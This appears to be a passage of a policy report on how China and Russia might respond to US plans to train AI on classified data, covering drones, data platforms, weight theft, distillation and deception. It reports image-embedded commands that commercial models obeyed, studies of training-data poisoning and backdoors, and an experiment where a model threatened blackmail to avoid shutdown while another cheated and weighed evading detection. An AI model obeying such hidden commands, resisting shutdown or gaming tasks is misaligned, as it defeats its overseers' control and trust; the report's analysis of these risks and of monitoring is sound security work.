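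Jamming is one of the PLA's stated worries. Many of the articles that Wang and colleagues read discuss limited bandwidth, delays and interference, which could cut a model off from its sensors and weapons. Others warn of backdoors, enemy attacks on computing centres and invented facts. Some officers fear that AI will enclose a commander in an "information cocoon", where he never sees reports that do not fit the model's assessment.

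In June 2026, the official newspaper *PLA Daily* described a related problem, in which models tell users what they want to hear even when it is plainly wrong (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper blamed training on human feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. A commander who favours an attack might then receive an assessment that supports it and leaves out the alternatives.

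Training on secret reports could make this worse. If analysts have spent years writing what their superiors wanted to read, a model trained on their work will learn to do the same. Recorded Future raises a similar concern about models trained on ideologically biased analysis. Other countries could have this problem too, but it may be more serious in China, where the military places so much weight on political loyalty.

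These complaints may partly serve the interests of the people making them. A researcher who writes that the PLA lacks data is also arguing for money to collect it, and *PLA Daily* has an established position to defend. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that the newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, and doubts that it can keep this promise. But CSET had already found Chinese defence experts describing obstacles to military AI in 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Complaints that last through several generations of models probably reflect real difficulties.

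The PLA's progress with AI is consistent with its doubts about the technology, since a military that does not know which uses will work has good reason to pay for many small, quick trials. Those doubts make it less likely that a model trained on classified data would soon transform the PLA's forces, but not less likely that the PLA will try to build one, because a shortage of good public data is a reason to use secret data.

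Wang and colleagues found little in these writings about escalation, loss of control over AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The PLA may discuss these dangers only in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts, so the scant coverage does not show that its leaders are unconcerned.

### Before and after March 2026

If China were merely copying the Pentagon's plan, its own work on similar models should begin after March 2026. The most relevant dated evidence runs as follows:

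| Date | Event | Time from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | DataExa launches Tianji | More than 2 years before |
| November 2023 | PLA researchers discuss training on state secrets | 28 months before |
| June 2024 | PLA and civilian researchers describe a Llama model for military intelligence | 21 months before |
| December 2024 | A state-owned institute seeks a patent on training with intelligence data | 15 months before |
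| March 2025 | A PLA unit requests a cyber range linked to DeepSeek | 12 months before |
| June 2026 | *PLA Daily* warns about flattering models | 3 months after |
| August 2026 | People linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visit the AI company Zhipu | 5 months after |

All the known evidence of interest in training AI on classified data predates the American report. The most intriguing later development is the visits to Zhipu, but the August visit was only the latest of several described in the House committees' report, and nobody has disclosed what the visitors discussed. DataExa also launched a military AI agent called MilClaw in March 2026, but it is a version of the civilian agent OpenClaw, which is enough to explain the launch.

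This is good evidence that China had its own reasons to start, as parallel modernisation predicts. It does not rule out a reaction to earlier American work, which PLA researchers were following. In May 2024, one of them analysed how the United States was exploring military uses of generative AI, including a Pentagon programme from May 2023 that used it to analyse open sources. As with the Third Offset Strategy, an American example may have helped Chinese officers argue for something they already wanted.

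The dates also provide little evidence about whether the American plan sped up China's work. China could, for example, have planned classified-data training in 2024 and then doubled its funding in April 2026 because of the Pentagon. No known source in Chinese or English, up to early December 2026, links a change in a Chinese budget, order or doctrinal text to the American training plan. But few sources are recent enough to have revealed such a link. The CSET study ends in December 2024, Recorded Future published in June 2025, and RAND's review stops in July 2025. The Pentagon's report deals mainly with 2024.

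Recent reports can contain old evidence. In their November 2026 account of cyber ranges, the House committees mention "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", the same functions that the Anhui unit requested in March 2025. Anyone who used the report's date for that activity would mistake an earlier project for a response to the Pentagon.

Budgets and doctrine are particularly slow to change. China announces its defence budget each March. The first budget that officials could have drafted in response to the plan is due in March 2027, and the published total will not show how much goes to AI. The PLA issued its current generation of joint doctrine in 2020, 21 years after the previous one, and its leaders have complained that they cannot easily make smaller updates in between. Unchanged doctrine nine months after the American report is therefore almost no evidence that China has not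 reacted.

Tenders should show a reaction sooner. With deadlines of three to six months, a unit that published a request in April 2026 could have had a prototype by October. Demand was already growing, and DeepSeek's success increased it further in 2025, so researchers would still need to separate a reaction from that growth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tenders for training intelligence models rose from 10 in the six months before March 2026 to 30 in the six months after. If tenders for other language models rose from 100 to 150 in the same period, general enthusiasm for AI would explain an increase from 10 to 15. The other 15 tenders might be due to the American plan or to the release of a better Chinese model for intelligence work. A tender or an internal order that cited the American plan would be stronger evidence, though Soviet designers cited SDI even for old projects.

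Nobody has published such a comparison, and making one may become harder. The PLA's requests from 2023 and 2024 have already disappeared from the internet. The PLA also has more reason to stop publishing such documents now that American researchers and congressional committees regularly quote them.

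## Russian military AI and battlefield data from Ukraine

The PLA has little recent combat data, but Russia collects more every day in Ukraine. On 12 October 2026, the Russian defence ministry announced a service that lets companies train neural networks on the ministry's drone video. This is the closest known Russian equivalent of the Pentagon's plan, although it involves image-recognition networks rather than language models. The ministry has not said whether any of the video is classified.

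### AI in drones and missiles

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times that no person had picked the drone's final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable.

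Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed reporters two guidance units with damaged but recognisable Nvidia Jetson parts, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів*. Nvidia described the Jetson Orin as a cheap model for civilian robotics and machine vision.

*Russische militärische KI-Fähigkeiten* (Nadibaidze, 2026) describes the drone as automatically selecting and attacking pre-programmed targets, so people had chosen the types of target beforehand and the drone found a specific one. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) reports that the drone had no connection to its operator at the time. Ukrainian jamming often cuts such connections, so Russia has an obvious reason to want drones that can finish an attack alone, whatever the Pentagon does.

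Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new air-launched cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) says the part "may indicate" the use of AI, but the same computer could also do ordinary image processing. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the modules had been found in several types of strike weapon by late November.

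Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look dependent on smuggled Western parts, but a recognisable computer in a wrecked drone is still better evidence than a ministry's announcement. It shows that the drone could run a trained neural network, but not what pictures the developers used to train it or whether any of them were secret.

### Command software

Much of the recent public information about Russian command software comes from one official, Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology. *«ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства»* (Сотак, 2026) is his November interview with the newspaper Kommersant.

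The main system is Svod, a set of linked digital services that inform soldiers about enemy aircraft, electronic signals and engineering works, and let neighbouring units exchange target locations. In December 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered its introduction in every Russian force grouping by September 2026. Shcherbinin said the ministry had met the deadline because all six groupings were using Svod's services to some extent. A grouping with a handful of users would meet that standard. He acknowledged that the ministry still had to add users and train instructors.

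Shcherbinin stressed that Svod is not an automated system for commanding troops. Six weeks earlier, the state news agency Sputnik had described it as one, saying its name stood for "Automated Troop Command-and-Control System". The ministry's more modest description is probably more accurate.

The ministry is also introducing AI that combines sensor readings, open sources and satellite intelligence, then identifies objects and the links between them. According to Коммерсантъ's *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ-систем* (2026), the software can recommend targets and choose weapons by speed, range, accuracy and cost. Shcherbinin said some of it was undergoing combat trials. Such software leaves no wreckage for Ukrainian investigators to examine, so outsiders have little beyond his statements to judge how well it works.

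He described AI recommendations, and Russian doctrine also leaves decisions to commanders. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the American research institute CSIS, finds that Russian doctrine has two uses for AI, interpreting sensor data and offering commanders forecasts and options. Progress has been slower with AI that analyses text, which CSIS attributes to immature designs, a shortage of certified software and organisational barriers.

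### The ministry's language model

The defence ministry runs a language model on its own network. More than 2,000 people in over 35 central military bodies have access, according to Коммерсантъ's *Доступ к языковой модели Минобороны получили более 2 тыс. человек* (2026). The model searches laws and regulations, summarises them and drafts short briefing notes. It is connected to two commercial legal databases.

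Users may work with documents marked "for official use", a Russian label for restricted information that is not a state secret. The system is therefore closer to the Pentagon's chatbots for sensitive unclassified work than to the models on its secret networks. The ministry is building a retrieval store of its own documents and plans to add ministers' orders and manuals. Shcherbinin's account does not mention changing the model's weights.

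The ministry can still try riskier uses through what it calls a military-technical experiment. This lets it test an AI tool that existing rules do not yet allow, as long as it limits the users or confines the tool to a separate part of the network. Коммерсантъ's *В Минобороны рассказали о режиме военно-технических экспериментов* (2026) gives faster adoption of AI as an example. Hegseth created his Barrier Removal Board for a similar purpose. A small trial of training on secret documents would fit the Russian procedure well, but there is no public evidence of one.

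### Few chips, many small developers

Several bodies share responsibility for Russian military AI. The president has a commission on AI, and the defence ministry has its own AI department. The department's head, Vasilii Yelistratov, said that technology passes both ways between civilian and military users, according to RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*. Sberbank, a state-owned bank, is one of the country's main AI developers. The ministry used to leave new software entirely to the defence industry, but under a ten-year digital plan it now wants to write the most important programs itself, as Shcherbinin explained in Коммерсантъ's *Минобороны займется критичными для армии IT-разработками* (2026).

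Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers have been the most successful at adding AI to drones, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. They have more varied data than firms that work only on closed military programmes and, unlike those firms, can keep retraining their models as customers use them. This would help explain why the ministry wants to share its combat video widely.

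All these developers are short of hardware. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, found that the companies depend on imported chips and that most were not under sanctions. It lists navigating without GPS and recognizing people and vehicles as the main uses of AI in Russian drones.

An analyst quoted by Russia.Post accepts that Russia barely competes in supercomputers or language models, but argues that computing power is "not so important" for military AI. This is true of drones. Fully training a recognition network with 25 million parameters, at 16 bytes each, takes about 0.4 gigabytes of memory for the network itself, plus memory for the images. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs 2,800 times as much for the model itself. Russia can train the recognition network on a good gaming computer, but training the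 language model takes a set of chips that Russia must smuggle or buy through intermediaries.

The argument is weaker for a model that reads intelligence reports. Even so, sanctions are unlikely to stop a determined state from getting the roughly 16 advanced chips that could be enough to fine-tune such a model.

### How Russia trains networks on combat video

Russian drone crews record their attacks so that commanders can confirm the results. The defence ministry's service, announced in October, gives developers a store of this video already prepared for training neural networks. The footage covers small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and larger multicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. *МО РФ создало сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения*, from the ministry's television channel Звезда, reports that more than 40 organisations had already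 connected to the service.

The ministry also wrote a single classification scheme for the objects in the video. If one company labels a vehicle "armoured carrier" and another labels the same vehicle "tank", a network trained on both sets will learn from contradictory examples. Developers upload their results to the service, which checks that they are complete and follow the scheme. The ministry can then train its own networks on the combined data.

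Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the trained networks are meant to be installed in combat drones later. The ministry has released no accuracy figures and has not said how many hours of video the dataset contains. It says encryption and certified security software protect the service, which suggests at least some of the material is sensitive. But Russia publishes a great deal of similar footage as propaganda, so a large part of the dataset may not be secret.

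The choice of video could also mislead the networks. *Минобороны запустило сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения. Подробности* (2026), in the government's official newspaper, Российская газета, describes the store as an archive of successful drone attacks. Suppose 60 Ukrainian vehicles are in the open and 40 are under camouflage netting, and drones hit 30 of the vehicles in the open but only 4 of those under netting. Netted vehicles would then make up 40 percent of the real targets but only 12 percent of the vehicles in the archive. A network trained on it would get the least practice with the vehicles that are hardest to find. A successful attack on a convincing decoy could also enter the archive with the wrong label.

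### Ukraine's data platforms

Ukraine opened its combat data to developers earlier than Russia and has disclosed more about doing so. In January 2026 it introduced the Dataroom, a secure environment built with the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). By June more than 100 companies were using it, mainly for algorithms that detect and destroy Shahed-type attack drones, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*.

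A second platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds millions of camera and infrared images from across the battlefield, including images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that systems trained on these data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry has an interest in attracting partners, and the 70 percent figure means little without the number of false alarms.

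On 24 August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's combat footage. Up to 12 British companies may use five million frames of it, but the data must stay inside the Ukrainian system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Livingstone (2026) says in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the companies will use the footage to develop AI drones. Keeping the footage in one place makes it harder to steal, but any trained model a company takes away may still contain traces of it.

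Five million frames would make only about 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train targeting models for drone swarms. That is about 54 billion frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and people have to label or check many of the useful ones. A few million well-chosen frames may therefore be more useful for training than a much larger amount of raw video. The same applies to Russia's footage, however much it has.

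Under both Ukraine's platforms and the Pentagon's plan, outside companies bring their models to government data, and the government keeps control of it. Ukraine was already doing this two months before the Pentagon's plan was reported. Ukraine's data are narrower than American intelligence files and easier to check, since a person can usually see whether a picture contains a tank.

### What Russian developers respond to

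No known Russian document or official statement links Russia's training service to American classified-data training. The service became public seven months after the report about the Pentagon, so it could be a reaction based on the dates alone, but it closely resembles the Ukrainian platforms in its data, users and purpose. More than 40 organisations were already connected on the day it was announced, so work on it must have started earlier.

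Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026) quotes the military analyst Alexei Leonkov, who said that Ukraine's backers were testing military AI against Russia and Iran. His comments are not ministry policy, and a state news agency has reason to present any Russian weapon as a reply to NATO. Shcherbinin offered a more useful clue when he named the American companies Palantir and Anduril as examples of the technology Russia was introducing.

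The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in Its Military Strategy* similarly argues that Ukraine used AI successfully with help from American companies, and that Russia responded by speeding up its own work on command systems, drones and air defence. If this is right, Russia is reacting to American products it meets on the battlefield, not to a plan for secure data centres in the United States. Halting that plan would then do little to slow Russia while Ukraine still used Palantir's software.

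Russia finalised its armaments programme for 2027–2036 in late December 2025, more than two months before the American report. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the programme calls for AI in nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications and electronic warfare. Svod's first trial, with the Centre grouping, also took place in 2025.

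In May 2026 Kommersant reported that neural networks might be allowed to train on state data, according to a headline listed in Говорит Москва's *Минобороны создало сервис для обучения нейросетей военного назначения*. State data could mean maps, court records or tax returns as easily as military files, so this is very weak evidence of a response to the Pentagon.

### Chinese parts, models and know-how

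The clearest evidence of Chinese help is the hardware in Russian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Chinese camera in the Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone. In 2025 it had also described the V2U, a drone whose small Chinese-made computer contained an American chip, the Jetson Orin. American chips can therefore reach Russia inside Chinese products, but this does not show that the Chinese government arranged the sale, because ordinary traders sell such parts.

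Russia could use Chinese language models without an agreement with China, because a Russian institute could fine-tune an open one on its own classified data, just as a PLA institute could. The Russian government restricts foreign language models at home, a policy Anna Ryzhova examines in the Center for Security Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control*. But according to Meduza, Russian weapons developers obtain Western chatbots as well as Western chips, so political distaste for foreign models may not stop military engineers from using them.

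Russia and China could both gain if Russia shared its battlefield data. Ukraine uses American weapons that Taiwan also has, including Patriot air defences and HIMARS rocket launchers. Russian video of those weapons under attack could help China train networks to recognise them, and China could supply chips in return. But the video would also reveal the weaknesses of Russian drones to a powerful neighbour. No public evidence shows that Russia has handed over a training set, but both governments would keep such a deal secret, so the lack of evidence is only weak evidence that no deal exists.

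Kempkey and colleagues describe knowledge exchange among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This could mean drone designs, tactics or captured equipment, and it is not evidence that the countries share training data or model weights.

### Whether smaller wars raise the risk of a larger one

Kempkey and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers pay too little attention to conflicts other than wars between great powers. These include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state, so Russia's war in Ukraine is one of them. They argue that such wars raise the risk of great-power war because outside powers can get drawn in, relations between those powers can deteriorate, and militaries can test AI and spread what works.

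For the direct route, they multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. They give no numbers, but suppose that for a single war these chances are 20, 10 and 10 percent. The risk of a great-power war is then 0.2 percent. If AI speeds up decisions so much that efforts to calm the situation fail 20 percent of the time, the risk doubles to 0.4 percent.

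They have considerable doubts about their own case. They judge only whether a risk rises, not by how much, and do not estimate the risk of great-power war from other causes. They treat the three routes separately. This could understate the total risk if the routes reinforce each other, but it could also count the spread of AI twice. They also think the effect of battlefield testing depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

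Kempkey and colleagues cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. People linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks were already increasing before those reports. The researchers conclude that only human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. A trained network could spread faster than a pilot's skill, because it is a file that anyone can copy. The readable software in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows how easily an enemy can obtain such a file.

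The argument is more convincing about the spread of weapons than about great-power war. Russia and Ukraine have each built systems that turn combat video into training data, and Britain has joined Ukraine's. It is much harder to say whether this makes a war between NATO and Russia more likely.

### How Russia could respond

If the Pentagon trains models on classified data, Russia will most likely keep expanding its own training on combat video. It has the data, the developers and enough computing power for small networks, and the war gives it a reason to continue.

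Russia could also fine-tune an open language model on secret staff documents or intelligence reports. It can obtain the hardware, and the ministry already has a language model, a protected network and a procedure for experiments. But the ministry is still connecting that model to unclassified orders and manuals, so a useful intelligence model is probably some way off. A small secret trial could be under way without any public sign.

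Building its own leading model and training it on all of Russia's intelligence would be far harder, because Russia is short of chips. Russia therefore has more reason than China to look for easier ways to weaken an American model, such as sabotage or deception. It could also seek limits through diplomacy, but its record is discouraging. Russia and the United States reportedly removed from a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI.

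The evidence on Russia is thinner than the evidence on China. There is no Russian equivalent of CSET's 9,000 procurement requests, and most of the recent official claims come from Shcherbinin. Much of the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy. It also covers only weapons that crash or that Ukraine shoots down, so it would not include a Russian model trained on secret reports and kept in a Moscow data centre.

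## Theft, copying and deception as alternatives to matching

China can train a model on its own secrets, but those secrets do not include what the United States knows about China. American files may record which Chinese launchers American satellites have found and which radio networks listening stations can read. China could not learn this from its own files, however many chips it used. It could therefore gain more from stealing the American model, imitating it, or corrupting the data it depends on than from building a matching model.

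### What a thief would gain

Training a model on classified data concentrates material from many guarded databases in one file. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. If engineers keep the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of extra ones, most traces of the classified data could be in a file a hundredth of that size.

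*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who stole model weights could erase years of technological advantage, make a race worse, and strip out any safeguards built into the weights. These warnings apply to any advanced model, but a thief who stole one trained on intelligence reports would also get traces of those reports.

A thief could not read those traces like an archive, because the model would mix real details with invented ones and the thief often could not tell them apart. The thief could, however, check details about its own forces. If a stolen model correctly described a hidden Chinese launcher, Chinese officers would recognize the description as accurate and learn that the Americans had found the launcher. They could also test their camouflage against the model in private. For these purposes, one theft could plausibly be more useful than years of spying, although the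 model would go out of date as units moved and changed their equipment.

### How well developers protect weights

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 RAND report that identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

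Public estimates put the leading AI companies well short of level 5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and closed models, thought most were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, and a few were starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places them at roughly level 3. These are informed guesses, because the companies do not publish full inspections of their defences.

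The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but adds that data centres might not withstand the strongest attackers. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, since a good intelligence service would hide its success and the victim might never notice. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) uses this incident to argue that a state could easily steal AI companies' secrets. Controlling two accounts is far short of having the weights, but Hacktron also had many fewer resources than a state.

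A Pentagon facility should be harder to steal from than a company's ordinary data centre. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists shielded buildings and government-standard vetting among the measures that the highest levels of protection may require, and secret facilities commonly have both. The study also points out that an organisation can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas know-how spreads through code, documents and conversation. Concentrating secrets in one weights file therefore makes the file more valuable but also easier to guard.

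Isolation protects a model less with every copy made, including any made for the model exchanges that Trump ordered. It also does little against a trusted employee. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working at the FBI, using access the FBI had given him.

Know-how could leak even if the model's weights stayed safe. An engineer could describe how to clean old intelligence reports or test a model for memorised secrets without revealing any of the secrets. A PLA laboratory could then apply the method to Chinese files, so this kind of theft would help China match the American model.

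### Copying through a model's answers

A rival can imitate some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers prompt one model and use its outputs to train another, as Toner (2026) explained to the US Senate. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

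In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling on an "industrial scale". The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges, mostly through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. In February, Anthropic had reported over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to Just Security.

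Some entries in the agencies' advisory make its details less trustworthy, though they do not refute its main charge. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies did not publish the underlying records.

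China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless the next day. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American source cited by AsiaOne.

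The US and Chinese governments agree that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is legitimate in itself, but they disagree about whether collecting those outputs in breach of a company's terms is theft. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) cites a Chinese legal scholar who considers such terms practically unenforceable and wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

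Sources also disagree about how much China gains from distillation. The American agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Cheung, who is critical of the practice, calls it important but not decisive. His review of dozens of Chinese papers shows some military interest in it. In one paper, members of a PLA unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well.

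Distillation of this kind would not work on a model on a classified network, because it requires a large number of answers. Chinese companies can buy subscriptions to commercial models, but only cleared users on a secure network could question the Pentagon's model, and the network's operators could log their questions. A spy who asked the model 200 questions a day, 250 days a year, would need 320 years to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. A few thousand answers might still be useful, but collecting them would require a recruited insider or a break-in, as ordinary espionage does.

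Distillation could still erode the American lead indirectly. The Pentagon plans to start from a copy of a company's commercial model, and Chinese developers can query the commercial version to transfer some of its general ability to their own models. The PLA could then train those models further on Chinese secrets. Copying would make a matching response cheaper, but it would not give China the American secrets.

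### Deceiving the sensors and the software

Deception requires no access to the model. The United States trains its systems on what its satellites, aircraft and listening stations observe, and China controls much of what they observe in and around its territory.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of real units. The Blue force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired on the decoys, which revealed the positions of its own guns. By the time the controllers stopped the exercise, Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. The account relies on the winning commander's explanation and gives no details of Blue's software, so poor software or poor tactics may explain Blue's losses.

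The PLA calls such methods "counter-AI warfare". *PLA Daily* has recommended attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power together. Attacks on data include using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms exploit a model's known weaknesses, and attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electronic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists polluting training data and planting backdoors.

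Chinese companies sell camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and devices that generate false targets. Their catalogues show that suppliers expect a market, but not what the PLA has bought or whether the products fool American systems. PLA procurement requests add a little evidence of demand, since one unit asked for material to make deepfakes.

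Text can also deceive a model. Cheung describes an experiment at Nanjing University of Science and Technology in which researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. Cheung's endnote for this claim lists a paper on a different subject, apparently because several notes are out of order, but another paper in his list has a matching title. The experiment used older commercial models, and a military system could screen its images first.

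In 2023, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned that rivals could use generative AI to forge technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts, according to Recorded Future. Recorded Future adds that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts, though it offers no confirmed case.

In their September advisory, the American agencies recommended a mild version of the same tactic. When AI companies suspect a user of malicious distillation, they would subtly alter their models' answers to make the copied data less useful. If the companies do this, Chinese developers will have to wonder which answers are wrong, and the PLA may inherit the errors when it adopts the developers' models.

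### Poisoned training data

Training a model on classified data makes a successful deception last longer. A decoy that fools a finished model spoils one answer, but if an analyst labels the decoy as a real launcher and engineers train on the picture, the mistake can affect later answers to every user. Similarly, an analyst who discovers a forged report can delete it from the files a model retrieves, but engineers would have to retrain a model that had learned from it.

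Very little false data may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents worked at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents, and 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. A larger archive might therefore give the Pentagon less protection than it expects.

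Gibberish is easy to notice, however, and would be of limited use to a foreign intelligence service. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes an experiment closer to what such a service would want. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of the training text with medical misinformation. The models made more harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean models on standard tests.

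Military conditions favour the defender more than these experiments did. The researchers put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a foreign service would have to get American agencies to collect its forgeries, analysts to believe them and engineers to select them. It also could not easily check the result. But it would have an advantage few hackers have, because American intelligence agencies seek out its communications and photograph its bases.

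### The model as a trusted insider

In the Lawfare article *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that intelligence agencies should watch their AI systems much as they watch employees with access to secrets. She is concerned with AI agents that have access to sensitive information, some freedom to act, and influence over what analysts see. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would have AI co-workers to help draft key judgements. Such an agent could leave out a report or make it seem unimportant before any person had read it.

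Graves argues that an agency can measure a model's accuracy without knowing whether the model is doing the job it was given. Her opening evidence is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude, running a fictional company's email account, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Most of the 16 models tested in similar set-ups showed some tendency to blackmail. Anthropic later reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model, and Graves does not expect a classified model to blackmail anyone.

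She compares the danger to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet counterintelligence section of Britain's MI6. Philby could influence how his own service understood the Soviet Union, as well as steal its secrets. Unlike Philby, a model may distort an assessment without any intent to betray, so the comparison fits best if a foreign service has poisoned the training data. The model would then advance that service's aims from inside the agency.

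Graves proposes that cleared counterintelligence officers track which data each AI agent has used and which assessments it has shaped. They would recheck models periodically, as agencies re-vet staff, and look for differences between a model's answers and its internal activity. Anthropic has developed a method that partly translates that activity into words. In one test, the method indicated that a model cheating on a task was also considering how to avoid detection. If a model proved unreliable, the agency would have to repair the software and review the assessments the model had influenced.

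Defense One recommends checking where data came from, looking for anomalies, keeping a safe fallback, and using decoys in every major American exercise. These proposals are sensible, but they take time, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves little of it. Rushing could make the Pentagon an easier target for its rivals.

### Less security without more spending on AI

These responses can make an arms race hard to see. Suppose China has ten mobile missile launchers and American analysts can find four. A model trained on classified images helps them find six in tests, but China then deploys decoys that bring the number back to four. China has spent nothing more on AI, so the reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations would look like zero, even though the decoys have cancelled the advantage the United States paid for.

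Both sides could also be in more danger than before. American commanders who trust the test results may think an attack would leave four launchers when it would leave six. Chinese commanders cannot confirm that the decoys work, so they may still fear losing six and prepare to fire earlier in a crisis. They might also build more launchers, in which case China would be competing through its missile forces instead of its AI budget.

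Theft could also raise American spending without raising Chinese spending on training. If the United States suspected that China had stolen a model, it might withdraw the model, abandon the intelligence sources the model had exposed and hurry to train a replacement.

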